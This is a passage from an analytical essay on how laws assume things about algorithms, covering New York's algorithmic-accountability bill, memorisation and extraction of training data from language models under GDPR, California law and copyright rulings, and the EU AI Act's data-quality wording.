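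The first duty rests on the assumption that a system's source code contains its logic. This was true of some of the systems Vacca had in mind. Columbia Journalism Review reported that he cited the assignment of students to high schools and a formula for fire protection. People wrote those procedures, and a specialist can read them. But the bill also covered trained models, including any used in predictive policing, and the assumption was already false for those in 2017.

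### The hearing of 16 October 2017

So many people came to the hearing that the committee moved to a larger room, where some still had to stand. An attendee, abehmiel (2017), published rough notes, *Algorithmic transparency legislation hearing 10/16/17*, with a warning that they may contain errors and omissions. According to the notes, witnesses raised quite different kinds of objections, often together.

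Some of the objections were technical and correct. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy pointed out that the same algorithm can give different results when trained on different data, so transparency about algorithms requires transparency about data. It wanted agencies to publish how they collect data, statistical summaries, and artificial data that resembles the real records without exposing anyone. City officials complained that the bill covered all software. "If you use a computer program, you're using an algorithm," one of them, Craig Campbell, told Vacca in an exchange that Kagan quotes. He had a point, since the bill would have covered any computer program that helped to target services.

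City staff also testified that code is a small part of decision-making because algorithms supplement human judgement. This argument was technically sound but incomplete. According to abehmiel, the hearing also included testimony that the city's welfare agency used algorithms to detect benefits fraud with no human review, and that a computer alone allocated public housing, with one appeal allowed.

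Officials also objected on security grounds, fearing that published code would help attackers. Several programmers answered that secrecy is a poor defence and that much of the internet relies on OpenSSL, a security program whose code is public. This is a good answer to concerns about software flaws, but it doesn't address the separate worry that people who know how a fraud detector works can avoid it. The police made a similar claim about patrols. Levinson-Waldman (2017), in *Testimony of the Brennan Center for Justice*, considered the risk remote because predictive policing programs pick out areas where officers spend part of a shift and don't reveal where each officer is. A Google employee, speaking as a private citizen, pointed out that most of the objections concerned existing programs and that the city could write new ones for publication from the start.

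Other objections had little to do with how the technology works. Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Google and Facebook, opposed publishing "sensitive" code. City staff said they would have to produce a new body of software. After the hearing, a spokeswoman for Mayor Bill de Blasio told Powles that publishing a contractor's proprietary information would breach the contract and "prohibit other companies from ever doing business with us". Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, doubted this, since New York is the largest customer many of these vendors will ever have.

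The police department's conduct also suggests that it was reluctant to disclose information. In 2016, Levinson-Waldman filed a freedom of information request about predictive policing technology on which the department expected to spend about $45 million over five years. The department refused in a one-page letter and released nothing until the Brennan Center sued, and even then it withheld the source code.

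According to ArtsJournal, an intermediate version of the bill would have made agencies report relevant information to a task force, and the de Blasio administration rejected that too. This rejection is the best evidence for separating the two kinds of objection, because nothing Princeton's researchers said about training data is a reason to keep a task force from learning which systems the city uses.

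### What the two duties would have revealed

If the lender with the four-weight model had been a city agency, its published code would have contained instructions to read the weights from a file, use them to score the applicant's credit use, missed payments and years on file, and accept anyone whose estimate is 80% or above. This code usefully shows which facts count and where the cut-off is. But it doesn't show that a missed payment lowers the score by a full point, because that number is in the weights file, which training produced. The bill mentioned neither weights nor training data. When the lender retrains the model, the applicant's estimate rises from 60% to 66%, but the code stays the same.

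Publishing the weights along with the source code would be enough to explain a model with four weights, but no one could interpret a complete file of millions of weights by reading it.

Kagan concluded that published code means little to the public without translators, and illustrated this by downloading 277 megabytes of code for an internet router and learning nothing about how it worked. That is true, but a single translator can serve everyone. New York's medical examiner for years used a program to analyse mixed DNA samples and kept its code secret. ProPublica's *New York City Moves to Create Accountability for Algorithms* describes how a federal judge lifted the secrecy order in October 2017, at the news organisation's request. A master's student in computer science had written a 60-page review of the code, and a Legal Aid Society lawyer told Vacca's committee that the code contained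 an error. Asked whether officials should look again at old cases, the city's chief medical examiner said they were "totally confident". People had written the program's calculations by hand, so inspecting the code could show what was wrong with them.

The bill's second duty would have revealed more about a trained model. If the agency's system returned a percentage, anyone could have recovered the whole model, a constant and three weights, with four submissions. A made-up applicant with zero for every input gets 95.3%, which corresponds to a score of 3.0, so the constant is 3.0. Raising only credit use to 100% lowers the score to 0.5, so its weight is −2.5. Entering only one missed payment gives 2.0, and entering only one year on file gives 3.2, so those weights are −1.0 and 0.2.

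A system that returns only "accept" or "refuse" reveals less with each query. A tester could find the level of credit use at which the real applicant would have succeeded by repeatedly halving the range, reaching the nearest percentage point in about seven tries. Systems that use dozens of interacting facts take far more tries. A researcher from Cornell Tech told the committee that such testing usually needs thousands of queries.

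This also means that vendors had more reason to fear for their trade secrets from the testing duty than from the demand for source code. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) had shown in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* that outsiders can copy commercial models by querying them. Thomas Ristenpart, a co-author, was in the Cornell Tech group that gave evidence on Int. 1696.

The testing duty also rested on the technical assumption that a system takes in one person's data and returns that person's result. Lending and bail scores work this way, but school assignment does not, because whether a student gets a place depends on every other student's requests. A predictive policing program takes crime records for whole areas, so an individual has no data of their own to submit.

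| System | What source code reveals | What submitted data reveals |
|---|---|---|
| School assignment | The whole procedure | Little, without all the other applications |
| Trained bail score | The facts used and any cut-off, but not their weights | How the score changes when one fact changes |
| Hand-written DNA program | The calculation, including mistakes | Whether it gets known samples right |
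| Trained policing model | The kinds of record used | Little, for one resident's data |

The two duties would therefore have complemented each other, though neither would have shown how a system treats groups of people in practice. Showing that requires a realistic set of cases, which outsiders seldom have. The city later required bias audits for hiring software. Goodman thought the duty to disclose code was unnecessary, and told Government Technology that a city can help people understand what a system looks at and what kind of criteria it uses without disclosing its source code.

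### A law with better technology and no duties

On 7 December 2017 the committee replaced the whole text, and four days later the council unanimously passed the new version, Int. 1696-A. De Blasio neither signed nor vetoed it, so it automatically became Local Law 49 of 2018 in January. Instead of imposing the two duties, the New York City Council's *A Local Law in relation to automated decision systems used by agencies* (2017) set up a task force to report within 18 months of its creation. Vacca told Powles that many of those involved "wanted to go a little slower".

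The new text shows a much better understanding of machine learning, which it names in its definition of an automated decision system. The task force had to consider how to explain a decision to the person affected and how to find out whether a system disadvantages people by race, age or other characteristics. It also had to consider whether the city could archive "data used to determine predictive relationships", a fair description of training data. These provisions respond to what the researchers said at the hearing. Kagan welcomed the change because it moved the work of explaining a system from the public to the people who run it.

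But the amended law only asked for recommendations on these matters. The enacted text, the New York City Council's *A Local Law in relation to automated decision systems used by agencies* (2018), stated that nobody had to follow them and exempted anything whose disclosure would reveal proprietary information or interfere with police operations. Powles and two Cornell Tech colleagues had warned the committee that companies would make "broad and baseless" claims of secrecy. Unlike *Dun & Bradstreet*, Local Law 49 named no authority or court to inspect the information and decide whether such a claim was justified.

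Harihareswara, a programmer who had testified, noticed two further weaknesses within days of the vote (*Bill 1696 and Learning Old Systems*, 2017). The mayor alone would appoint the task force, and nothing required it to meet in public.

The council's amendment removed a misconception from the bill, but it also removed every duty to disclose. A narrower amendment could have added weights and data summaries to the publication duty, exempted ordinary office software, and kept public testing for systems that score individuals. Witnesses had proposed parts of this. The breadth of the cuts and the administration's earlier refusal to accept even private reporting to a task force suggest that resistance from the city and its vendors was the larger cause.

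### The task force and the missing systems

The task force included experts such as Meredith Whittaker, co-founder of the AI Now Institute at New York University. The director of the Mayor's Office of Operations chaired it, with two other city officials as co-chairs. The law gave the task force no power to demand information, so it depended on what agencies volunteered.

The city volunteered very little information. At a council hearing in April 2019, more than a year after the law took effect, officials said they had not yet settled on a definition of automated decision systems, although the law contained one. They also could not name a system for the task force to study in detail, according to a Verge article republished by techyes. By then, some task force members were publicly accusing the city of withholding information and turning the project into a publicity exercise.

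Without systems to examine, the members could discuss procedures only in general terms. The report of the New York City ADS Task Force (2019), published that November, offered "consensus-based recommendations to guide the Administration". De Blasio responded with an executive order that created a position to oversee the city's algorithms. Critics were unimpressed, as the title of Nextgov's *New York Just Set a 'Dangerous Precedent' on Algorithms, Experts Warn* (2019) shows. In December the AI Now Institute (2019) published its own "shadow report" on the task force.

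We can learn little from the failure about whether explanation or code disclosure works, because the city tried neither. It does show that expertise could not replace access, since some members knew exactly what to ask about a trained model but the city gave them none to examine.

In January 2020 the New York Civil Liberties Union was still telling the council that the public had a right to know which automated systems the government uses, how widespread they are and what kinds of decision they make (NYCLU 2020). It gave qualified support to another bill, Int. 1806, which became Local Law 35 of 2022. The law requires agencies to report every year on the algorithmic tools they use, including each tool's purpose and the type of data it analyses, but they don't have to publish source code.

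## Whether a trained model contains the data it learned from

The GDPR gives people rights over the data itself as well as a right to know the logic of a decision. They can require an organisation to show them the personal data it holds about them (Article 15), correct mistakes in it (Article 16) and, in some circumstances, erase it (Article 17). The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) of 2018 grants similar rights. A lender that looks customers up in a table can comply with all three kinds of request by printing, editing or deleting a row.

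The technical assumption here is that information about each person is stored separately, so that someone can find it and change it without affecting anyone else's. That is true of a database but not of the four-weight loan model, and it is less clear whether it is true of a large language model. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, observe that authors who sue AI companies describe the models as giant copy machines, while the companies answer that models contain only "statistical correlations". People arguing about privacy law have given much the same two answers, each of which is right about some texts but not others.

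### How repeated text gets into the weights

Each time a language model in training predicts the next *token* (a word or part of a word), the training process adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the correct token more likely. A sentence that occurs once in the training data contributes one small set of adjustments, and billions of other sentences then push the same weights in other directions. If thousands of websites have copied the sentence, it pushes the weights the same way thousands of times. The model may eventually give each successive token a probability close to 100%, so anyone who types the start of the sentence gets the rest.

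Encoding a training text in a model's weights is called *memorisation*, and getting the text back out is called *extraction*. No single weight holds the text, but extraction proves that the weights as a whole encode it. Cooper and the legal scholar Grimmelmann wrote in an earlier paper that "there is nowhere else it could be."

Microsoft's Phi 4 shows the effect of repetition. Its developers didn't train it on whole copyrighted books, yet when Cooper and colleagues tested it on a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates, it reproduced four short stretches. These included passages Coates quotes from the King James Bible and a 2004 speech by Barack Obama, which many websites have also copied. Repetition doesn't fully explain memorisation, though. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 49% of *The Alchemist*, while two Chinese models of similar size had memorised 4% and 6%.

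### What the measurements found

The usual test takes a passage of 100 tokens, gives the model the first 50 and checks whether it continues with exactly the next 50, which is about 37 words. Because a chatbot normally draws each token at random, Cooper and colleagues calculated the probability of the exact continuation by multiplying the probabilities of its 50 tokens. If a model gives every correct token a 90% chance, its chance of producing all 50 is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. The researchers counted a passage as extractable if its probability was at least 0.1%, which requires about 87% per token.

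The researchers checked the 0.1% threshold on books published after Meta had finished collecting Llama's training data. In one such novel, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, the most likely continuation had a probability of about 1 in 10 quadrillion. Luck is therefore a poor explanation for any probability above 0.1%.

The main experiment covered 200 books and 14 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The team moved the 100-token window through each book ten characters at a time, which gave about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*. The table shows how much of two books lies in continuations that a model had at least a 1% probability of generating. Richard Kadrey, who wrote *Sandman Slim*, was one of the writers who sued Meta.

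| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.3% |

All three models had both books in their training data. Average memorisation rates don't show how much memorisation varies between books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from the collection of nearly 200,000 books, but it had memorised practically all of George Orwell's *1984*.

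The researchers also gave Llama 3.1 70B the opening of *Harry Potter*, "Mr. and Mrs. D", and had it continue from its own output. They used about 100 lines of standard code, which also inserted chapter headings where the model stopped. The model generated a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1.

These figures are not estimates for books in general, because the team deliberately chose half of the 200 titles and included popular ones. They are also lower bounds. The test found 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* in Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prompts and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. A probability of 0.1% suggests that a user would need about 1,000 tries to extract a passage, but this can exaggerate the difficulty. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), Cooper and colleagues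 report that a method that follows several likely continuations at once, instead of drawing tokens at random, often recovers a nearly exact version of such a passage in one try.

Commercial chatbots are harder to test because outsiders can't see the probabilities and the companies have trained the models to converse instead of continuing a text. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) therefore counts only long, nearly exact matches and acknowledges that this misses some memorised text. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, considers it well established that some of these models have also memorised enormous amounts of copyrighted material.

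In the same note, Cooper disputes a much higher figure from another 2026 paper. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reported that commercial models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book after further training on other books. Its measure counted any five consecutive words that matched the book anywhere, and the researchers generated about 100 times as much text as the book contains, so a phrase such as "two cups on the table" could match by chance. The prompts also contained detailed plot summaries, which risked giving away some of the wording. Cooper wrote the note because people planning lawsuits were asking about the 85–90% figure, which would be unsafe to rely on in either a lawsuit or a legislative hearing. Cooper does accept the paper's longest matches, which run to hundreds of words.

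All of these experiments concern books, while privacy law mostly covers shorter and rarer strings. The 50-token minimum, which is meant to rule out coincidence, would exclude every phone number. Yet some short strings are also unlikely to be produced by chance. A random guess at a ten-digit number is right once in ten billion tries, so a model that returns the correct one has very probably memorised it. But a model can produce a correct email address of the form firstname.lastname@company.com just by learning the pattern.

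### Access, correction and erasure in practice

Suppose a chatbot tells people, falsely, that a certain dentist has lost their licence. The dentist asks the company for everything it holds about them. The company can search its training files and stored conversations for the name, but it has no index for looking up the name in the model's weights. It could question the model about the dentist and send the answers. The experiment with *Beloved* suggests that those answers would be incomplete, because the model's output depends on the tester's prompts.

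Correction is even harder, because the false claim may appear nowhere in the training data. The model can produce it by combining a real name with the kind of story that often appears in news reports about dentists. The developer then has no wrong entry to correct and has to prevent the model from producing the claim.

*Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?*, by Francis, Do and Gray, lists four erasure methods that an official analysis suggested to California's legislators in August 2024.

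The quickest option is an output filter, a program that checks prompts and answers and blocks those that mention the dentist. It costs little compared with training, and OpenAI offers a form for requesting something similar. But the company has to keep the dentist's name to recognise it, even though the request was for deletion. A filter also doesn't affect copies of the weights that other people have downloaded.

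Another method is to leave the dentist out of the training data and retrain the model. This takes a moment for a model with four weights. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 3204 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024) gives an estimated training time of four to seven months for GPT-4, one of the models behind ChatGPT, so a company could realistically retrain only when it builds its next model. Retraining is the most dependable method, but it works only if the company finds every copy of the data it wants to remove. Phi 4 reproduced parts of a book that its developers had left out of the training data, because other sources in the data quoted the same passages.

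Fine-tuning the model to refuse questions about the dentist takes less computing power, but there is evidence that this kind of training hides text without removing it. OpenAI's training had made ChatGPT unlikely to recite its sources, but Cooper describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers fine-tuned it again, through a publicly available service, and extracted parts of *New York Times* articles. The experiment doesn't directly test erasure, because OpenAI had not been trying to delete those articles, but it does show that a model's failure to recite a text is weak evidence that the text has been deleted.

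The last method is to change the weights directly. This is one form of *machine unlearning*, the attempt to turn a trained model into what it would have been without certain data, without retraining it from scratch. The loan model shows why this is difficult. The borrower whom the lender added moved the weight for missed payments from −1.00 to −0.96. If training stopped there, the lender could undo the change by subtracting 0.04. But suppose training continued with a second borrower, who had the same figures but didn't repay. The model now estimated that this borrower had a 66% chance of repaying, instead of 60%. This larger error led to a larger correction, which moved the weight to −1.026. Subtracting the first borrower's 0.04 gives −1.066, but a model that had never seen that borrower would have a weight of −1.060.

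The difference is tiny here, but a large model makes an enormous number of such steps, and each depends on all the earlier ones. It is also hard to check whether unlearning has worked. The most direct way would be to train a second model without the data and compare the two, but unlearning is supposed to avoid that retraining. In late 2024 Francis and colleagues described unlearning research as being at an early stage.

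### Hamburg's answer and Europe's

*Large Language Models and Personal Data*, a discussion paper that Hamburg's data protection authority published in July 2024, concludes that language models store no personal data. If that is right, most of these difficulties are irrelevant to the law. People would have rights only over what goes into a chatbot and what comes out, and a company could use a model that someone else trained unlawfully, because the violation ended with the training.

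The paper first argues that tokens don't refer to anybody. A model splits the name "Mia Müller" into "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and according to the paper, the weights record only that "ller" often follows "Mü". By the same reasoning, a filing cabinet would contain no personal data, because a single letter of the alphabet doesn't refer to anybody either. A model contains a sentence if the sentence can be recovered from its weights, and some texts can be. The authority also points out that training, unlike encryption, has no key that restores all the original data. That is true of the dataset as a whole, but the model could still reproduce the one sentence that concerns Mia Müller.

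The authority's second argument is better. Under the case law of the EU's Court of Justice, information counts as personal data only if someone can identify the person by lawful means and without disproportionate effort. Extraction takes expertise, and researchers usually compare the output with the training data, which outsiders rarely have. The authority mentions an attack that cost only $200 in queries, but says this figure leaves out the skill, the time and the comparison with nine terabytes of text. However, someone checking whether a chatbot reveals their own address doesn't need the training data. The effort also differs between models and changes over time, so this argument can support a conclusion about one model on a given date, but not about language models in general.

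In September 2024, Ireland's data protection authority put the question to the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities. In Opinion 28/2024, adopted that December, the board rejected the general claim that models trained on personal data are anonymous (European Data Protection Board, 2024). It wrote that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters and that authorities must decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting someone's data directly from it, or of obtaining that data through queries, is "insignificant" for "any data subject".

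Those last words matter because averages are a poor measure of memorisation. A company that reports a 0.6% extraction rate has not shown that the risk is insignificant for people whose details appear on thousands of websites. The Board also wants a model that anyone can download to be examined more strictly than one that only employees use, and it warns that passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks tested.

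This standard fits the experimental results much better than Hamburg's. But it creates uncertainty, because a developer has to prove a negative about every person in its training data, and two national authorities could reach different conclusions about similar models.

California gave a third answer in September 2024, when Assembly Bill 1008 (AB 1008) amended the CCPA to state that personal information can exist in various formats, including "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information".

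| | Hamburg paper | Opinion 28/2024 | AB 1008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can personal data be in a model? | No | Yes, depending on the model | It can be in an AI "system" able to output it |
| What does erasure apply to? | Inputs and outputs | Also the model, unless it is anonymous | Unclear, but probably outputs |
| What must a developer show? | Nothing about the stored model | That extraction is very unlikely for anyone | The text sets no threshold |

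### What California's legislators heard

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the sponsor of AB 1008, chaired the Assembly's privacy committee. In April 2024 the committee's staff analysed another of her bills, AB 3204, and rejected the idea that a model stores data like a database. They wrote that an Excel spreadsheet stores data in neat columns, while a neural network spreads each piece of data across all its connections. They were right about that, and about why nobody can simply delete an entry. But under the heading "An AI never forgets", they also compared models to black holes that retain everything forever. Data can influence a model's weights without being retained. For example, *Sandman Slim* influenced Llama's weights, but almost none of the book is recoverable.

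AB 3204 would have required companies that trained AI on the personal data of at least 1,000 people or households to register and list the categories of data they used. That duty didn't depend on the exaggeration, because companies can do both regardless of what a model's weights contain.

AB 1008 began as a conservation bill before Bauer-Kahan replaced its contents. The June 2024 version listed "the model weights of artificial neural networks" among the formats of personal information. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1008 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024), Bauer-Kahan argued that language models are effectively a form of data compression, "similar to .zip files". As evidence, Bauer-Kahan cited *Language Modeling Is Compression*, a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind and Meta.

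The comparison rests on a misreading of that paper. Compression programs save space by giving predictable text short codes, and a language model is good at predicting text, so it can help compress a file it has never seen. The compressed file is separate from the model. If a business sent a buyer personal information in this form, the information would be in the file, and the CCPA would already apply to it. A .zip archive also returns every document exactly, whereas Llama 3.1 70B returns only a small fraction of its training books.

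The bill's opponents were no more accurate. A coalition of industry groups told the committee that weights "do not contain personal data" and that nobody can extract such data in identifiable form. The committee's analysis lists sixteen opponents and no supporters, and it cites no research except the compression paper. Senators who relied on the analysis therefore had to choose between two wrong descriptions of what a model contains.

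The disputed sentence was still defensible, because it stated that personal information *can* exist in weights, which is very likely true for some models and some people. Bauer-Kahan nevertheless agreed on 2 July to replace "model weights" with systems "capable of outputting personal information". According to the committee's analysis, the change was a response to "confusion from opposition". The new wording replaces a claim about storage with one that people can test by asking the system questions. It is also broader in one way, because a chatbot that looks up an address on the web can output it without having memorised it.

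Staff at California's privacy agency recommended supporting the amended bill. In a memo to the agency's board, Mahoney (2024) wrote that the CCPA already obliged businesses to answer requests for access, deletion and correction of personal information in AI systems. The memo gave a weak technical example, in which researchers gave ChatGPT's programming interface the names and e-mail addresses of *New York Times* reporters, and it could then output "those names and addresses". As described, the experiment shows only that a model can repeat what someone has just supplied. It would be evidence of memorisation if the model had also returned addresses the researchers had not supplied.

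The Assembly gave the bill final approval by 55 votes to 15, according to LegiScan's *CA AB1008*. In a letter urging Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and seven other groups correctly objected to how the bill's author had used the compression paper. They also wrote that "model weights are just numbers", but a digital photograph is also stored as numbers. They cited the Hamburg paper, then two months old, without mentioning that it describes itself as a contribution to a debate and upholds people's rights over outputs. Newsom signed the bill on 28 September.

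AB 1008 may change less than either side expected. According to the official August analysis, companies can comply with a deletion request by preventing an output, and one of the four methods it lists, filtering, does not change the weights. The CCPA also exempts "publicly available" information. The bill's June version would have withdrawn that exemption for data that companies automatically collect from websites, but Bauer-Kahan agreed to drop this part too. Francis and colleagues note that training data often comes from exempt sources.

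### Lyrics in Munich, photographs in London

In copyright law, the question becomes whether a model is, or contains, a copy of a work. Two European courts gave apparently opposite answers in November 2025.

In Munich, the German music rights society GEMA sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German authors. GEMA argued that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics and reproduced large parts of them word for word in response to simple questions, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). On 11 November the court largely agreed. It held that both storing the lyrics in the model's parameters and reproducing them in answers were unlawful, as CMS's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* explains. It granted an injunction and damages.

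The court recognised that a developer can't easily remove training data from a model, but still required OpenAI to prevent further infringements. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* suggests output filters, licences and retraining for future versions. Filters would address only half of the judgment, since they would leave the lyrics in the weights.

The London case concerned Stable Diffusion, an image generator from Stability AI. The photo agency Getty Images claimed that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the UK. The judge, Joanna Smith, dismissed this claim. In a passage quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory, she held that the model "does not store any of those Copyright Works" and that its weights are purely the product of learned patterns.

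According to William Fry's *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was an infringing copy because creating its weights in the UK would have infringed copyright, not because the model stored Getty's photographs. The London court therefore never had to weigh evidence of extraction like GEMA's, and its ruling is not a finding that models never store works. The two courts also examined different models and applied different statutes, so both could be right about the facts.

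Neither ruling is final. Smith allowed Getty to appeal, and *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, published by The National Archives, calls the legal point "both novel and important". MME (2026) reports that OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, and *GEMA v. OpenAI*, an online case summary, lists the appeal as pending before Munich's Higher Regional Court. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the Munich court had also pointed to a Hungarian case, C-250/25, in which the EU's Court of Justice could clarify the rules for all member states.

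The question matters most for open-weight models, because if a model is itself a copy of a book, every download distributes another copy. US courts can award damages of up to $150,000 for each infringed work and order the destruction of infringing copies. Cooper and colleagues think that some models could legally be derivative works of some books, though US courts had not been receptive to this argument. Their results also make class actions difficult, because one model had memorized much more of J. K. Rowling's book than of Kadrey's.

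### Which rules need a record to exist

The GDPR's rights of access, correction and erasure can work directly on a model only if it is something like a database, where someone can find the information about one person, read it, and change it separately from the rest. The assumption that a model works this way looks outdated. For a credit model with four weights, it was enough to delete the borrower from the training file, because nobody could reconstruct a borrower from four numbers. When the EU adopted the GDPR in 2016, specialists already knew of exceptions, though a model that could recite a whole novel was still years away. The European Data Protection Board cites a paper on recovering data from models that dates from October 2015.

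Other rules apply to actions a company can identify and control, whatever the weights contain. The company knows which files it collected for training, so it can show that it had a legal basis for using them, list their categories in a register, or delete someone's page before the next training run. Duties about the quality of training data also apply to those files. A ban on disclosing a person's address applies to the chatbot's answer, whether the address came from the weights, a web search or a guess.

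Copyright's ban on copying and the Board's test for anonymity depend on what is in the weights, but neither requires the data to be stored there as a separate record. A court can find that a model contains a song if the model recites it on request, without knowing which weights are responsible. Extraction tests supply the relevant evidence for such rules, as long as the result concerns the particular work or person and not an average.

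The mismatch is greatest when a rule applies whether or not the model holds a distinct record of the data, but the remedy depends on there being one. For example, an authority may find that a model can reveal the dentist's address and then order the company to erase it from the weights. Legislators could avoid this by specifying results and deadlines: the company must block the output immediately, remove the data from its training files within weeks, and leave it out of the next model. The company could do all of this, and show that it had, without locating the data among billions of weights.

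## Demands for error-free data and truthful output

The GDPR gives people the right to have mistakes in their own records corrected. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act went much further, requiring the data behind a high-risk system to be free of mistakes. Two years later, China's internet regulator proposed requiring everything a chatbot generates to be true. Both drafts treated correctness as something developers can guarantee, whereas the final versions only require developers to work toward it.

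### Five words in Article 10(3)

Article 10 of the AI Act covers three kinds of data. Developers use training data to set a model's weights, validation data to choose between versions of the model, and testing data to measure how well the finished version works. The Commission wanted all three to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". Digital Watch's *EU AI Act* shows the three institutions' wording side by side. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 10* gives the final wording, which the 2026 amendments left unchanged.

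| Version | Errors | Completeness | Representativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, 2021 | "free of errors" | "complete" | "representative" |
| Council, 2022 | "to the best extent possible, free of errors" | Also "to the best extent possible" | "representative" |
| Parliament, 2023 | "appropriately vetted for errors" | "as complete as possible in view of the intended purpose" | "sufficiently representative" |
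| Final Act, 2024 | "to the best extent possible, free of errors" | The same, "in view of the intended purpose" | "sufficiently representative" |

The Council acted first, in October 2021, when Slovenia, which then chaired its meetings, asked the member states for written comments on the first 29 articles. The cover page of the Council of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021) shows that at least sixteen governments sent comments. France took the chair in January 2022 and redrafted Articles 8 to 15 with those comments in mind, according to a progress report from the Council of the European Union (2022).

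France's draft, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), added "to the best extent possible" because, according to the covering note, data sets "can never be completely free of errors". The note doesn't attribute the change to any particular government.

Parliament's June 2023 version also covered labels, which are the right answers attached to examples, such as "repaid". It required data to be vetted for errors rather than free of them. The law firm Baker Botts warned that even vetting "may be technically demanding". Parliament wanted the quality criteria to apply only as far as was "technically feasible" in a particular market, but negotiators dropped this clause. The final Act applies the softened standard to labels in a recital, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* reproduces.

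Parliament's wording would have been easier to enforce. An inspector can check whether a developer vetted its data. To judge whether the data is as clean as possible, the inspector needs to know how many errors remain and how many more the developer could have found. Suppose a file contains 10,000 wrong labels and each full check catches 90% of the remaining errors. The first check leaves 1,000, the second 100 and the third 10, and each takes about as much work. "Appropriately vetted" allows a developer to stop when another check would add little for the use in question, while "to the best extent possible", read literally, might require a fourth. Article 8 reduces this problem by letting developers take the generally acknowledged state of the art into account when they comply.

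### Wrong labels and an accurate model

France gave a correct reason for the change in its note, and could have added that a model doesn't need perfect data to make good decisions.

The lender from the earlier examples might have a file of 2,000 past borrowers. Of the 1,000 who never missed a payment, 90% repaid their loans. Of the 1,000 who missed at least one, 40% repaid. A model trained on this file with missed payments as its only input estimates a 90% chance of repayment for the first group and 40% for the second. The lender's usual cut-off is 80%, so it accepts the first group and refuses the second.

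Now suppose a clerk recorded the wrong outcome for one borrower in ten, at random. In the first group, 90 of the 900 people who repaid are recorded as defaulters, and 10 of the 100 defaulters are recorded as having repaid, so there are 810 + 10 = 820 recorded repayments. In the second group, there are 360 + 60 = 420. A model trained on these records estimates repayment rates of 82% and 42%. It makes the same decisions as before, although 200 of its 2,000 labels are wrong.

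If a share *p* of a group repaid and the clerk records a share *e* of the outcomes wrongly, the recorded repayment rate is *p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*e*. As long as *e* is below one half, the safer group still looks safer, but every estimate moves towards 50%. At *e* = 15%, the first group's estimate falls to 78%, and the lender refuses everybody. Errors therefore matter, but how many are acceptable depends on how the lender uses the estimates.

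The harm also depends on where the errors are. Suppose the clerk made no random mistakes, but one branch in the south wrongly recorded 100 borrowers as defaulters. In the southern half of the first group, 450 of the 500 people repaid, but the file now shows only 350. If the model also uses region as an input, it estimates a 70% chance of repayment for southerners with no missed payments and refuses them all, while accepting northerners who are no more likely to repay. This file has half as many errors as the one with the clerk's random mistakes, but it does far more harm.

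Article 10(3) sets one standard for training, validation and testing data, but wrong labels have a more direct effect in testing data. If one test label in ten is wrong, a model that is always right scores 90%, and a worse model that has learned to repeat the labeling mistakes may score higher. When Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius remarked in 2021 that data sets are often far from error-free, they cited a paper by Curtis Northcutt and colleagues on label errors in the test sets of machine learning benchmarks.

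### True records and a biased model

Error-free data can also produce an unfair model. Another invented file covers 1,000 borrowers who each missed one payment, and every entry is true. 950 of them have steady wages, and 40% of that group repaid. The other 50 are seasonal workers who missed a payment in winter and caught up in summer, and 90% of them repaid. If the file has no column for seasonal work, the model can only learn the overall repayment rate, which is (380 + 45) / 1,000, or 42.5%. It therefore refuses all the seasonal workers, even though they are among the lender's safest customers.

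The file may even be representative, since seasonal workers could make up exactly 5% of such applicants, but it lacks a relevant fact about each person. Whether the 2021 wording required the lender to add that fact depends on what "complete" means. It could mean that no borrower is missing, that no box is empty, or that the file has a column for everything that affects repayment. The final Act helps a little by referring to the intended purpose, so a developer at least knows what the data has to be complete for.

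Bias can also come from the choice of label. A lender might train a model on its loan officers' past decisions instead of on repayment. If the officers' distrust of people from one district influenced those decisions, the model will learn the same bias, even if the records are accurate.

The Commission evidently knew that correct data can be biased, because another paragraph of its proposal required developers to examine their data for possible biases. The same paragraph required them to identify "data gaps or shortcomings" and work out how to address them, which makes little sense if the data must already be complete. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius also noticed that, under recital 44 of the proposal, data needed to meet these standards only "sufficiently" and in view of the system's purpose. Article 10(3) contained a misconception when read by itself, but the Commission probably didn't share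 it, and the sentence looks more like careless drafting. The wording could still have caused problems, because the article, unlike the recital, binds developers.

### Technical correction or business pressure

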